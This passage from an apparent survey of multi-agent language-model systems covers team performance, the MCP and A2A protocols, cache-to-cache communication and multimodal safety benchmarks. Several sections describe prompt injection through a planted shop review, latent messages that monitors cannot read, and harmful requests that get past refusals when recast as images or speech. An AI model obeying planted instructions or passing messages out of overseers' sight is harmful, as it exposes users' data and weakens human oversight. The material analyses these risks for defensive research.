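The team also used far more tokens. According to Anthropic, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many. When Anthropic analyzed results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%.

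These figures suggest that much of the team's gain came from using more tokens, and Anthropic writes that teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". But the figures come from a different test, so they don't mean that token use explains 80% of the gain. Anthropic reports no comparison in which the single agent could use as many tokens as the team.

Anthropic considered teams a poor choice for tasks in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other's work, including most coding tasks in 2025. Its lead agent also had to wait for every subagent in a group to finish, so one slow search could hold up the rest.

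### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested more systematically when teams of agents help. The first version covered 180 configurations. Kim and Liu (2026) summarized it for Google Research in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*. A later version covers 260 configurations, combining nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with five ways of organizing agents and six benchmarks. *Nature Machine Intelligence* has since published the study as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026).

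In the independent arrangement, agents work alone and a program joins their answers without comparing them. Decentralized agents debate each other, and centralized agents work under an orchestrator that checks their results. The hybrid arrangement has an orchestrator and some direct messages between agents. The table shows success rates in percent. Turns are rounds of reasoning and response, and the next subsection explains the error factor.

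| Arrangement | All six benchmarks | Finance | Crafting | Turns | Error factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 46.6 | 34.9 | 56.8 | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0 | about 55 | 17.0 | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7 | 60.9 | 33.2 | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3 | 63.1 | 28.2 | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2 | 60.4 | 34.6 | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The finance tasks resemble the work of a junior analyst. They are easy to divide among agents because one can study news about regulation while others study company filings and the effects on operations. With an orchestrator, the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%.

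The Minecraft crafting tasks consist of steps that depend on each other, and every kind of team did worse on them than a single agent. Independent agents did worst, scoring 70% lower than the single agent. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting needed an agent. Across all six benchmarks, the gains and losses nearly canceled out, and the best arrangement beat the single agent by only about one point.

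Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb: adding agents tends to help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time, and to hurt when it succeeds more often. In their equation, the effect of adding agents is

b₁ + b₂P,

where P is the single agent's success rate on a standardized scale. They estimated b₁ = 0.040 and b₂ = −0.236, so the effect is zero at P = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, which corresponds to about 45% in ordinary terms. The rule predicted the right direction in 15 of 16 later cases. But the 95% interval for b₁ runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be well above or below 45%. The estimate for b₂ also loses statistical significance in a stricter analysis that allows for similarities between results from the same benchmark.

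The best team size varies too. In a test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in application development, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but total token use kept rising as the team grew. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) cites a much larger experiment, with 1,024 agents on one task.

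### How errors spread between agents

Kim and colleagues define the error factor in the table as the extra work that coordination failures cause, and they estimated it from the tokens in the agents' logs. The value of 17.2 for independent agents therefore does not mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. On average, independent agents failed 63.0% of the time and a single agent 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. Agents with an orchestrator failed 1.01 times as often as a single agent. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other differences between the teams, the error factor had no significant effect on success by itself.

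An orchestrator did help with some kinds of mistake. Agents sometimes ignored facts they had already established. This happened in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases for single agents, 24.1% for independent agents and 8.3% for teams with an orchestrator. Adding direct messages between the agents raised the rate of coordination failures, such as misunderstood messages, from 1.8% to 12.4%.

*OrchestraBench* (2026) planted one error at the first stage of a chain of Claude agents and counted how many later stages the error corrupted. Errors that were not obvious corrupted an average of 0.93 later stages in a chain of three and 4.67 in a chain of seven, or about 0.9 more for each stage added. Errors in calling a tool did not spread, because the agents redid the calculation themselves. Agents can therefore stop an error when they have an independent way to check it.

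Builders may be able to find weak points before they connect the agents. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) used the responses of individual agents to predict how errors would spread through a team. The predicted rankings agreed well with the measured ones (average correlation of 0.81 across ten subject areas). The predicted amounts were much less reliable, off by an average of 0.49 in the worst area.

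### Teams and single agents at equal cost

Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same budget for reasoning, but apparently not the same total number of tokens. Teams with an orchestrator had nearly the same success rate as single agents but about a third of the success per 1,000 tokens, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. Several studies from 2026 compare teams and single agents on a fixed budget or examine what the extra tokens achieved.

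Extra computation can make a team of agents look better than it is. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) shows this with results from Choi and colleagues. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. But a majority vote on the agents' first answers, before any debate, was right 74.7% of the time, so the improvement came from asking five times, and debate reduced that gain.

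A simple model shows how this can happen. Let p be the share of agents with the right answer, a the chance that a round of debate corrects an agent that is wrong, and b the chance that it misleads one that is right. The share changes by

(1 − p)a − pb,

which is positive only if p is below a/(a + b). If debate corrects 30% of wrong agents and misleads 10% of right ones, this threshold is 75%. A team that starts at 60% improves to 66%, while one that starts at 90% falls to 84%. Real debates are more complicated, since the chances probably depend on how many agents agree, but the model suggests one reason why capable agents gain less from working together.

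Debate also costs more than the number of agents suggests, because each agent has to read what the others wrote. If K agents each answer in T rounds and read the other agents' latest messages after the first, the debate uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate answers, where r is the length of an answer divided by the combined length of the prompt and the answer. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, this comes to 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20. A fair comparison would therefore give the single model 20 attempts, not five.

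Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team of agents beat a single model that answered once. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times. Across all comparisons with repeated answers or a matched budget, the teams scored an average of 4.2 points lower than the single model.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares single agents with teams, under the same limit on reasoning tokens, on questions that require combining several facts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over two question sets and four models. In the sequential team, each agent passes its results to the next.

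| Reasoning tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debating team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

The teams had a clear advantage only at the smallest limit, which left almost no room for reasoning. Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's strength with the data processing inequality, which limits messages between agents as it limits captions. But their argument assumes that a single agent makes perfect use of its context. When they replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, the sequential team did better, perhaps because working in separate steps helped it filter out the noise.

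The argument also changes when the agents start with different information, since communication can then supply what a single agent lacks. But having different information isn't enough by itself. In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi that split the evidence between agents, debating agents scored below random guessing on four-option questions.

Teams did even worse in customer service. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) compared a single agent with a team of three in about 7,950 simulated conversations. The team consisted of an orchestrator, a database agent and a company policy adviser. It scored 28 points lower on average when its token use was capped at a level based on the single agent's. Without the cap, it at best matched the single agent's score, using 5.5 times as many tokens. In two cases where the 45% rule predicted a gain, the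 team scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent.

This is weaker evidence against teams than it appears. The orchestrator never received the descriptions of the tools it was telling the database agent to use, and about three-quarters of its orders to change the database were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi acknowledge that this broke one of the conditions they set in advance. They built a fix but did not repeat the full experiment with it.

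*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (September 2026) reports that a team only tied with a single agent, even with two to three times the computation. *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) provides a counterexample. With $300 to spend on speeding up a program for an AMD chip, a single agent made it 1.65 times as fast and a team 2.13 times as fast.

In another of its experiments, a single agent and a team of agents each had 20 hours and up to $1,000 to make a program run faster. Their results were about equal after each had spent $200, but the single agent could spend only that much before the deadline. The team spent $509 and produced the fastest version. Working in parallel can therefore be worth paying for when time is short, even if each dollar achieves no more.

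### Connecting agents from different companies

Anthropic controls every agent in its research system, so it can choose how they communicate. Agents from different companies need an agreed format. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to tools, data and services, as Jones (2026) explains in *MCP Is Growing Up*. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent give a task to another without knowing how the other agent works.

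Suppose the cyclist asks an assistant to book a Thursday repair for a broken chain. The bicycle shop has its own booking agent, made by another company. The assistant first fetches the booking agent's "agent card", which describes what the agent can do and how to reach it. A sample card from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, also lists the kinds of input and output the agent supports. The assistant can send the photograph of the chain if the shop's card includes images, but if the card lists only text, the assistant has to describe the damage in words and may leave out something the mechanic needs.

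The assistant then sends an A2A message, which has its own identifier and one or more parts. Here the parts are the request and the photograph. The booking agent opens a task with another identifier, which the assistant can use to check the task's progress. The assistant can also request a list of unfinished tasks in the conversation. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the list may include only tasks the assistant has permission to see.

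The booking agent uses MCP to connect to the shop's calendar. It gets a list of the calendar's functions and calls the one that returns free times. If it needs to hold a slot while the cyclist decides, the calendar can return a reference number, which the agent includes in its next call. Once the cyclist agrees, the agent books the slot through MCP, marks the task as complete and reports back to the assistant through A2A.

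The companies also need to establish identity and permissions. A2A now supports signed agent cards. A valid signature shows who issued the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the agent is competent or honest. The calendar should let the booking agent add appointments without giving it access to customers' payment details. MCP's latest version brings its permission rules closer to OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two common standards for logging in and granting limited access. It also requires checking which server issued a login response. The Agentic AI Foundation says this prevents attacks that confuse one server with another.

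Recording who asked for what is harder because the request passes through two protocols. A2A identifies the assistant's message and the task, but the calendar's log may show only that the booking agent made an appointment. If the cyclist later denies requesting it, the shop has to connect the two records, which it could do by storing the A2A task number with each appointment.

### MCP and A2A in late 2026

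Both protocols are in use, and both changed considerably during 2026. Google announced A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). IBM's competing protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports support from more than 150 organizations and use in several industries. An organization can support a standard without using it much, so the number of supporters is weak evidence of how many tasks agents exchange.

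The current version of MCP, dated July 28, 2026, is the largest revision since launch, according to its maintainers. It removes the opening exchange between client and server and the sessions that followed it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries the information needed to process it, so any copy of a server can answer, which makes large services easier to run. Developers get at least twelve months' notice before the project removes a feature.

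### When passed text contains instructions

Neither protocol solves the main security problem of linked agents. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one sequence of tokens, and it can follow a sentence in the material as if it were an instruction. An attack that exploits this weakness is called prompt injection. For example, someone could post a review of the bicycle shop that tells AI assistants to send the customer's home address to a stranger.

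Linking agents makes the problem worse because the agent that reads the review may not be the one that can cause harm. In a system like Anthropic's, a subagent might read the review and repeat the sentence in its summary. The lead agent receives it from its own subagent rather than from an unknown website, and may have access to private files that the subagent lacked. A signed agent card doesn't help, since the subagent really did send the message. Displaying an identity may even encourage misplaced trust. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), which tests eight models as orchestrators, argues that a subagent's displayed identity can hijack the orchestrator's decisions.

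One defense is a filter that looks for suspicious instructions. Even a good filter gives limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If it catches 99% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A second agent can also review the first agent's proposed actions. The evidence on reviewing is mixed and comes from tests of ordinary mistakes rather than attacks. The orchestrators that Kim and colleagues tested caught some errors. The policy adviser that Yang and Shi added did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, though it gave advice only when asked and could not block anything. In *OrchestraBench*, false information planted in the agents' context spread down the whole chain. A reviewer that reads the same text can be misled by the same instruction.

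Limiting what each agent can do is more dependable because it doesn't require the model to recognize an attack. A subagent that reads reviews but can't open private files or send messages can't leak the address by itself, whatever instructions a review contains. The builder can also restrict the subagent's output to a rating and a price, so that no instruction can pass to the lead agent. But then the lead agent can't learn that the shop closes early on Thursdays, even if every review mentions it. And if the cyclist wants the shop to collect the bicycle from home, some agent must be able to send the address, so the builder may want the cyclist to approve that step.

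## Cache-to-Cache and ThinkOmni: linking models without passing text

Agents that exchange text have to write it one token at a time, and the text keeps only part of what the sending model computed. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most 17.2 bits. The hidden state used to choose that token might contain 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total, which is about 3,800 times as many. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a paper on systems whose agents exchange such numbers, puts the difference at 1,000 to 10,000 times.

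These figures measure capacity, much of which may hold nothing the receiving model can use. If both models read the same question, the sender's numbers can only supply knowledge from the sender's weights or save the receiver some computation.

Trained connectors already pass numbers between an encoder and a language model, and Qwen2.5-Omni's Thinker passes hidden states to its Talker. Cache-to-Cache and ThinkOmni instead link two complete language models without changing either model's weights.

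### What a key-value cache holds

Each layer computes a key and a value for every token. Attention uses the keys to weight earlier tokens, and its result is the weighted sum of the values. A token's key and value do not change while the model writes its answer, so the program stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for every new token.

The cache for a piece of text can also hold information from the text before it, as Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) showed in *Cache-to-Cache*. They had a model read some worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the examples' part of the cache. The model answered 62.3% of questions correctly, compared with 58.4% when it had read only the question. The question and the length of its cache were the same both times, so the question's keys and values must have held some information from the examples.

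### Projecting one cache into another

In Cache-to-Cache (C2C), two models called the Sharer and the Receiver read the same question. Their caches differ in size and meaning, so a trained network, the fuser, converts the Sharer's cache and adds the result to the Receiver's. For layer n of the Receiver,

C′ₙ = Cₙ + gₙFₙ(Cₙ, Sₘ),

where Cₙ is the Receiver's own cache, Sₘ is the Sharer's cache at the matching layer, Fₙ is the fuser for that layer and gₙ is a gate, which is either 0 or 1 once training is over. The Receiver then writes its answer using C′. The system pairs the two models' final layers, then the ones before them, and so on. If the models split words into tokens differently, it splits each of the Receiver's tokens again with the Sharer's tokenizer and uses the longest piece.

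Fu and colleagues trained only the fuser, on 500,000 examples, using the ordinary next-token loss on the Receiver's answers. Adding to the Receiver's cache was essential. When they replaced it with the converted cache, accuracy averaged only 20.7% on four multiple-choice tests.

The table shows averages on the same tests for a Receiver with 0.6 billion weights (Qwen3-0.6B). Unless stated otherwise, the Sharer is Qwen2.5-0.5B.

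| System | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver alone, after further training | 41.5% |
| Sharer alone | 41.6% |
| Sharer sends text to Receiver | 42.6% |
| C2C, with a second copy of the Receiver as Sharer | 46.4% |
| C2C | 48.0% |

C2C was also faster than exchanging text. On one test, exchanging text took 1,596 milliseconds per question, mostly to generate the Sharer's message of about 80 tokens. C2C took 445 milliseconds, including 90 for the fusion.

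The comparison with text is less favorable to C2C than it appears. The text system's prompt limited the Sharer to one sentence of necessary background knowledge, without the answer, so a better message might have closed part of the gap. Most of C2C's gain also doesn't depend on a second model, since linking the Receiver to a copy of itself gave 9.5 of the 11 points and a different Sharer added only 1.5. The fuser has 478 million weights, nearly as many as the Receiver, so the fuser itself could have learned how to answer such questions. A later design, *Latent Cache Flow* (2026), links the same two models with only 6.24 million trained weights.

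With a much stronger Sharer, there may be little reason to use a Receiver at all. Qwen3-4B averaged 76.6% on its own. Its cache raised the small Receiver's score to 51.4% with the standard fuser and 68.7% with a more complex one, and the standard version took slightly longer than using Qwen3-4B directly. C2C looks more useful when the Sharer has knowledge but can't present it. An untuned version of Qwen3-4B scored only 2.6% because it often failed to follow the instructions, yet the Receiver reached 48.8% with its cache.

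### Checking what a cache transmits

A receiving model's score can improve even if the model doesn't use the content of the message. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tests for this by giving the receiver a cache from a different question, which should lower accuracy if the content matters.

In the main test, the sender reads four pairs of invented words, such as "invyqqz" and "zevrlel". The receiver is given one of the words and has to pick its partner from four options, which it can't know without the sender. LatentMAS, which passes caches between copies of the same model, was right every time with Qwen3-8B, compared with about 24% of the time when the sender had read irrelevant pairs. With C2C, the receiver was right 23.0% of the time with the correct cache and 22.7% with the wrong one. KVComm, which passes only some of the cache's layers, scored 31.6%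 with the correct cache and 22.6% with the wrong one.

So C2C transmitted no detectable information about the word pairs. Cheng and colleagues tested one released version and do not claim that its benchmark gains are false. Fu and colleagues trained their fusers with both models reading the same text, which may be why the link failed when only the sender had the facts.

Even LatentMAS gained little from the right cache when the receiver could solve the problem alone. On school math problems, Qwen3-8B scored 93.68% with the right cache or a wrong one. On medical questions, having some normal cache evidently mattered much more than having the right one. Filling the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, while using another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4.

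Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, found that a message's content mattered more on harder math problems. LatentMAS raised Qwen3-4B's score by 15 points. With a message from another problem, 8.33 of those points remained, so the other 6.67 depended on the right message. Passing a cache can therefore convey useful content, but a builder has to swap caches between problems to find out whether it does.

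### ThinkOmni: combining two models' predictions

Omni models, which accept sound and pictures, often reason less well than the best text models. *ThinkOmni* (Guan, Tu and colleagues, 2026) combines an omni model with a text-only reasoning model by adding their scores for each possible next token. Neither model needs further training.

Let x be the text so far, including the answer already written, and O the images, sound or video. M_O is the omni model and M_R the reasoning model. In the basic version, the combined scores are

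z = M_O(x, O) + α[M_R(x) − M_O(x)],

and the usual exponential formula turns them into probabilities. The bracket is the difference between the two models' scores when neither has the sound or pictures. It therefore isolates what the reasoning model would change, and α sets how much this counts.

Suppose the cyclist sends a video of the clicking pedals, and the answer so far reads "The click comes once per turn of the pedals, so the fault is in the". The wheel turns at a different rate from the pedals, so "crank" is a better continuation than "wheel". With invented scores and α = 1:

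| Next word | Omni model with video | Omni model, text only | Reasoning model | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| crank | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| wheel | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The probability of "crank" rises from 45% to 86%. The reasoning model never receives the video, but it can use the text the omni model has already written about it.

A fixed α works poorly because some words depend on the video and others on reasoning. ThinkOmni therefore calculates α for each token from two distances between probability distributions. D_R is the distance between the reasoning model's predictions and the omni model's text-only predictions, and D_P is the distance between the omni model's predictions with and without the media. Then α = D_R − D_P, limited to the range from 0 to 1, with a lower ceiling for the first few tokens. The full formula is

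z = (2 − α)M_O(x, O) + αM_R(x) − M_O(x).

At α = 1 the formula is the same as the basic version. At α = 0 it leaves out the reasoning model and doubles the effect of the media on the omni model's scores.

The results for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, in percent, depend on the guide:

| Test | Alone | DeepSeek-R1-Distill as guide | Qwen3 as guide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MathVista (math with images) | 66.8 | 68.8 | 70.2 |
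| MathVision (math with images) | 25.0 | 28.2 | 32.9 |
| MathVerse (math with images) | 40.2 | 42.0 | 45.1 |
| MMAU (audio) | 71.5 | 73.8 | 75.5 |
| Daily-Omni (video with sound) | 57.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 |
| OmniBench (images with sound) | 42.1 | 43.2 | 43.6 |

The 7.9-point gain on MathVision's 3,040 problems is too large to be chance. The 1.5-point gain on OmniBench is about the size of the standard error of a single score, and the reasoning model may not be responsible for it. Strengthening the effect of the media without a guide raised the OmniBench score by 1.0 point, almost as much as the 1.1 points gained with the DeepSeek guide. On MathVista, the same method without a guide lowered the score by 0.3 points, so the guide clearly contributed to the gain in math.

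Guan and colleagues also tried linking the models through text. The omni model described the input, and the reasoning model answered from the description. This setup scored 61.0 on MathVista and 32.3 on OmniBench, worse than the omni model alone. One likely reason is that the reasoning model had no way to get details missing from the description.

ThinkOmni takes 72 milliseconds per token, nearly three times as long as the omni model alone, which takes 25. The two models need the same vocabulary because the formula adds scores token by token. A builder can switch to a newer guide without training, but only if it shares that vocabulary.

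### Why separately trained models can be joined

The individual numbers in two models' embeddings have no common meaning, but the relations between embeddings may be similar. In 2022, Moschella and colleagues proposed describing each item by its similarity to a fixed set of reference items, or anchors:

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, aₘ)).

Suppose model A places a chain at (1, 0), a bell at (0, 1) and a pedal at (0.8, 0.6). Model B has the same arrangement rotated by 90 degrees, with the chain at (0, 1), the bell at (−1, 0) and the pedal at (−0.6, 0.8). The pedal's coordinates differ, but its similarities to the chain and the bell are 0.8 and 0.6 in both models. A network that takes these similarities as input instead of the coordinates could work with either model. In 2025, Jha and colleagues trained translators between the spaces of different text-embedding models without any paired examples,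 which can work only if the spaces have similar shapes.

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, offers an explanation. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their architectures, data and modalities differ. The name refers to Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances. Much of the evidence comes from neighbor overlap. If a vision model's ten nearest neighbors for a picture and a language model's ten nearest neighbors for its caption have three items in common, the overlap is 0.3.

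Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, objected that some similarity scores rise with model size even without real convergence. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the larger models are more likely to produce a high score by chance. Gröger and colleagues therefore compared each score with scores from shuffled data. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), this largely removed the trend for measures of overall similarity but not for neighbor overlap. Larger models were still more similar in which items they placed near each other, but not in how far apart they placed them.

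Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in October, in *From Plato to Aristotle*, that applying the correction to the best match across layers can itself remove the overall trend. They conclude that overall convergence remains an open question.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models scored 0.864 on a common measure of overall similarity, while trained ones scored only 0.612. A high score can therefore come from similar architecture rather than from learning about the same world. This is a good reason to distrust raw scores, but it doesn't explain why models with quite different architectures agree on neighbors. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but accepts that there is no consensus on what the models converge to.

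Part of the dispute is about definitions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that the hypothesis can't be assessed without specifying which differences between representations count. If any linear map is allowed, almost any two models can match on a small sample. With 500 examples and embeddings of 1,000 numbers, a matrix can usually turn one model's embeddings of those examples into the other's exactly, even if the models have nothing in common.

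C2C's success is weak evidence for convergence because its fuser is more flexible than a matrix. C2C also doesn't need strong convergence, since training can make up for large differences between caches. Methods without training need caches that agree much more closely. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) describes CacheFuse, which takes a weighted average of two models' caches, and tests it only on models with the same tokenizer and cache dimensions.

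### Drexler's vector language

In *Language for Intelligent Machines*, a summary of his much longer report *QNRs*, Drexler (2021) proposed "quasilinguistic neural representations", or QNRs, as a shared medium for AI systems. A QNR has embeddings instead of words and a graph linking those embeddings instead of grammar. Since an embedding can stand for any word and a graph can represent any sentence structure, Drexler argues that QNRs can express everything natural language can, and more.

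A message about the cyclist's photograph might contain one embedding for the chain and another for the sprocket, joined by a link meaning "fell from". The sprocket's embedding could record its exact size and wear, which a caption would leave out. Drexler wanted AI systems to exchange such messages and also save them in large stores that other systems could search, compare and correct, much as people use a library.

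C2C and LatentMAS achieve only a small part of this. They pass vectors that carry more detail than words, but the vectors have no explicit graph, and other systems can't look up or correct individual facts in them. Each cache also fits only one model, so if developers replaced that model, a library of its caches would be unreadable without converters.

Fu and colleagues came closest to a common language when they converted the caches of two Sharers into one shared space, from which two Receivers could read. With this shared space, each new model needs its own converters instead of a fuser for every partner. The Receivers improved a great deal, but using both Sharers was hardly better than using the stronger one alone.

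In *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, Drexler argues that QNRs would also tend to be easier to interpret than today's models, because separate concepts would have separate representations that people could inspect and edit. A reader objected that a system restricted to simple, understandable graphs could match an unrestricted one only by moving the complicated processing into its unrestricted parts. Drexler replied that agents performing particular tasks could rely on a large shared store and need only limited resources of their own. Less knowledge would then be hidden in each agent, but the networks that read and write the store could still be opaque. Another reader noted that the proposal doesn't mention drift. If the networks keep learning, the meaning of a vector may gradually change, which would make old entries in the store misleading.

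### What people can no longer read

When agents exchange caches, there is no transcript to check. Suppose a subagent reads the planted review that asks for the cyclist's home address and passes on its cache instead of a summary. A text filter can't examine the cache, and the builder can't restrict the message to a rating and a price. The receiving agent may well act on the review. When Cheng and colleagues gave LatentMAS the cache from another example, about 64% of its answers matched that example's word pairs, compared with about 22% in a control.

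Fu and colleagues suggest that the lack of explicit text may benefit privacy, since it limits how much content a message exposes. It also makes messages harder to supervise. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) warns that an operator could cause this loss of oversight without bad intent. The paper also acknowledges that text is imperfect for oversight, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. But investigators can at least compare the text with what the model did.

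People might regain some oversight by decoding the vectors. A natural language autoencoder uses one network to describe a model's internal numbers in words and another to try to rebuild the numbers from the description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training rewards descriptions for allowing accurate rebuilding, not for helping a person tell true accounts of the numbers from false ones. The two networks could even develop a private code that looks like ordinary English. Tests on one trained system found no such code, which is encouraging, but the result may not hold for other systems. Decoding also weakens the privacy benefit, since an eavesdropper could use the same tools.

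Builders can also limit where vectors replace text. *HyLaT* (2026) describes agents that exchange both text and vectors. The vectors cluster by subject, so a monitor might be able to identify a message's subject, but that would reveal little about what the receiver is supposed to do. ThinkOmni keeps the whole answer in text, and a builder could log how much each model contributed to every word.

Passing text along with caches can improve accuracy. In a small experiment by Fu and colleagues on math problems, a system that passed both scored 78.0%, compared with 61.2% for text alone and 62.6% for caches alone. People can read the text in such a system, but they can't tell from it what the cache adds. A cautious builder might therefore allow caches only between agents that can't open private files or send messages, and allow only text in messages to agents that can.

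## Safety tests across modalities and across combinations of models

Restricting each agent does not make a system safe if the agents can do together what none of them can do alone. Suppose a shop's website shows the first four digits of a customer's eight-digit phone number, and a delivery company's website shows the last four. Either site alone leaves 10,000 possible numbers, but anyone who uses both can get the whole number.

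Each part can even reveal nothing on its own. Suppose the private detail is a single digit d. One service shows a random digit r, and the other shows the last digit of d + r. Either digit alone leaves all ten values of d equally likely, but subtracting r from the second digit, and adding 10 if the result is negative, gives d.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formalizes the problem. Agents start with some capabilities and gain others through rules. If every rule has the form "A gives C", joining two agents creates no new danger, because any chain that ends in a forbidden capability starts from a single capability, and the agent that has it could have followed the chain alone. One rule of the form "A and B together give C" is enough to change this, because one agent may have A and the other B. The paper concludes that designing the parts better cannot fix the problem. This is too strong,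 since the shop could hide the whole phone number, though it would lose a useful feature and have to guess what other companies reveal.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no test of individual agents can be perfect, meaning that a pair is safe exactly when both members pass. For example, suppose agent A₁ reveals one half of a customer's phone number and B₁ reveals the other half, while A₂ and B₂ do the same for a second customer. The pairs A₁ with B₂ and A₂ with B₁ are safe, so all four agents must pass. But A₁ with B₁ is unsafe, because together they reveal a full number. A stricter test could fail both A agents, but it would also ban safe pairs.

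### The same request in 24 forms

Similarly, a model that refuses a harmful request in text may comply when the same request arrives as a picture or a recording. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 972 harmful requests on subjects such as fraud and privacy violations, each put into 24 forms, for a total of 23,328 test cases. The forms include plain text, pictures of written words, generated images and videos, and synthetic speech with or without noise. Half of them combine text, speech, and a picture or video.

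A model that can't understand a recording won't carry out the request in it, which could be mistaken for safety. Pan and colleagues therefore also asked each model a harmless question about what the input contained, and counted only the inputs it understood. Let A be the share of these that led to a harmful response and R the share that the model explicitly refused. The safety score is

S = (1 − A)(1 + 0.5R) / 1.5.

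The open model MiniCPM-o 2.6 did worst when given a picture with text. It gave a harmful response 73.3% of the time and refused 16.5% of the time, so its score was 0.267 × 1.083 / 1.5 = 0.19. A model that never gave a harmful response and never explicitly refused would score only 0.67. This scoring penalizes models that answer with a warning and a safer suggestion, as some closed models tend to do. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a later benchmark, counts such answers as refusals.

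Pan and colleagues also calculated a consistency score, e^(−5σ), where σ is the standard deviation of a model's scores across the forms. They first posted the benchmark in August 2025, and the current version covers 11 models. The table shows harmful response rates for six of them:

| Model | One modality | Two | Three | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% | 0.82 |
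| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% | 0.62 |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.1% | 36.8% | 36.6% | 0.42 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.6% | 47.3% | 60.2% | 0.45 |
| Unified-IO 2 | 60.3% | 57.8% | 64.9% | 0.83 |

For nine of the 11 models, the rate rose with each modality added to the input. VITA-1.5 had one of the lowest rates for single modalities, so testing those alone would have been very misleading about its safety. Consistency alone isn't a sign of safety, since Unified-IO 2 had the highest consistency score because it was unsafe with nearly every form of input.

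The table's comparison of Gemini 3 Pro with the older Gemini 2.5 Pro is doubtful. Gemini 3 Pro's rate for three modalities is more than twice as high, yet the reported safety scores are almost the same, at 0.75 and 0.76. The formula gives only about 0.64 for Gemini 3 Pro's rates. Averaging over the forms can't explain a gap that large, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong. The judging also adds some error. Five language models voted on whether each response was harmful, and their verdict matched that of human reviewers 89.6% of the time on a sample of 500.

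### What happens to a language model's safety training

Builders often make unified models by training an existing language model further, which may undo that model's earlier safety training. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,939 malicious requests. On the text-only requests, the language model Qwen2.5-7B responded safely 98.1% of the time. The rate was lower for three unified models built on it: 89.4% for Show-o2, 66.0% for Tar-7B and 51.4% for BAGEL. Trouble interpreting images can't explain the drop, because these requests contained none.

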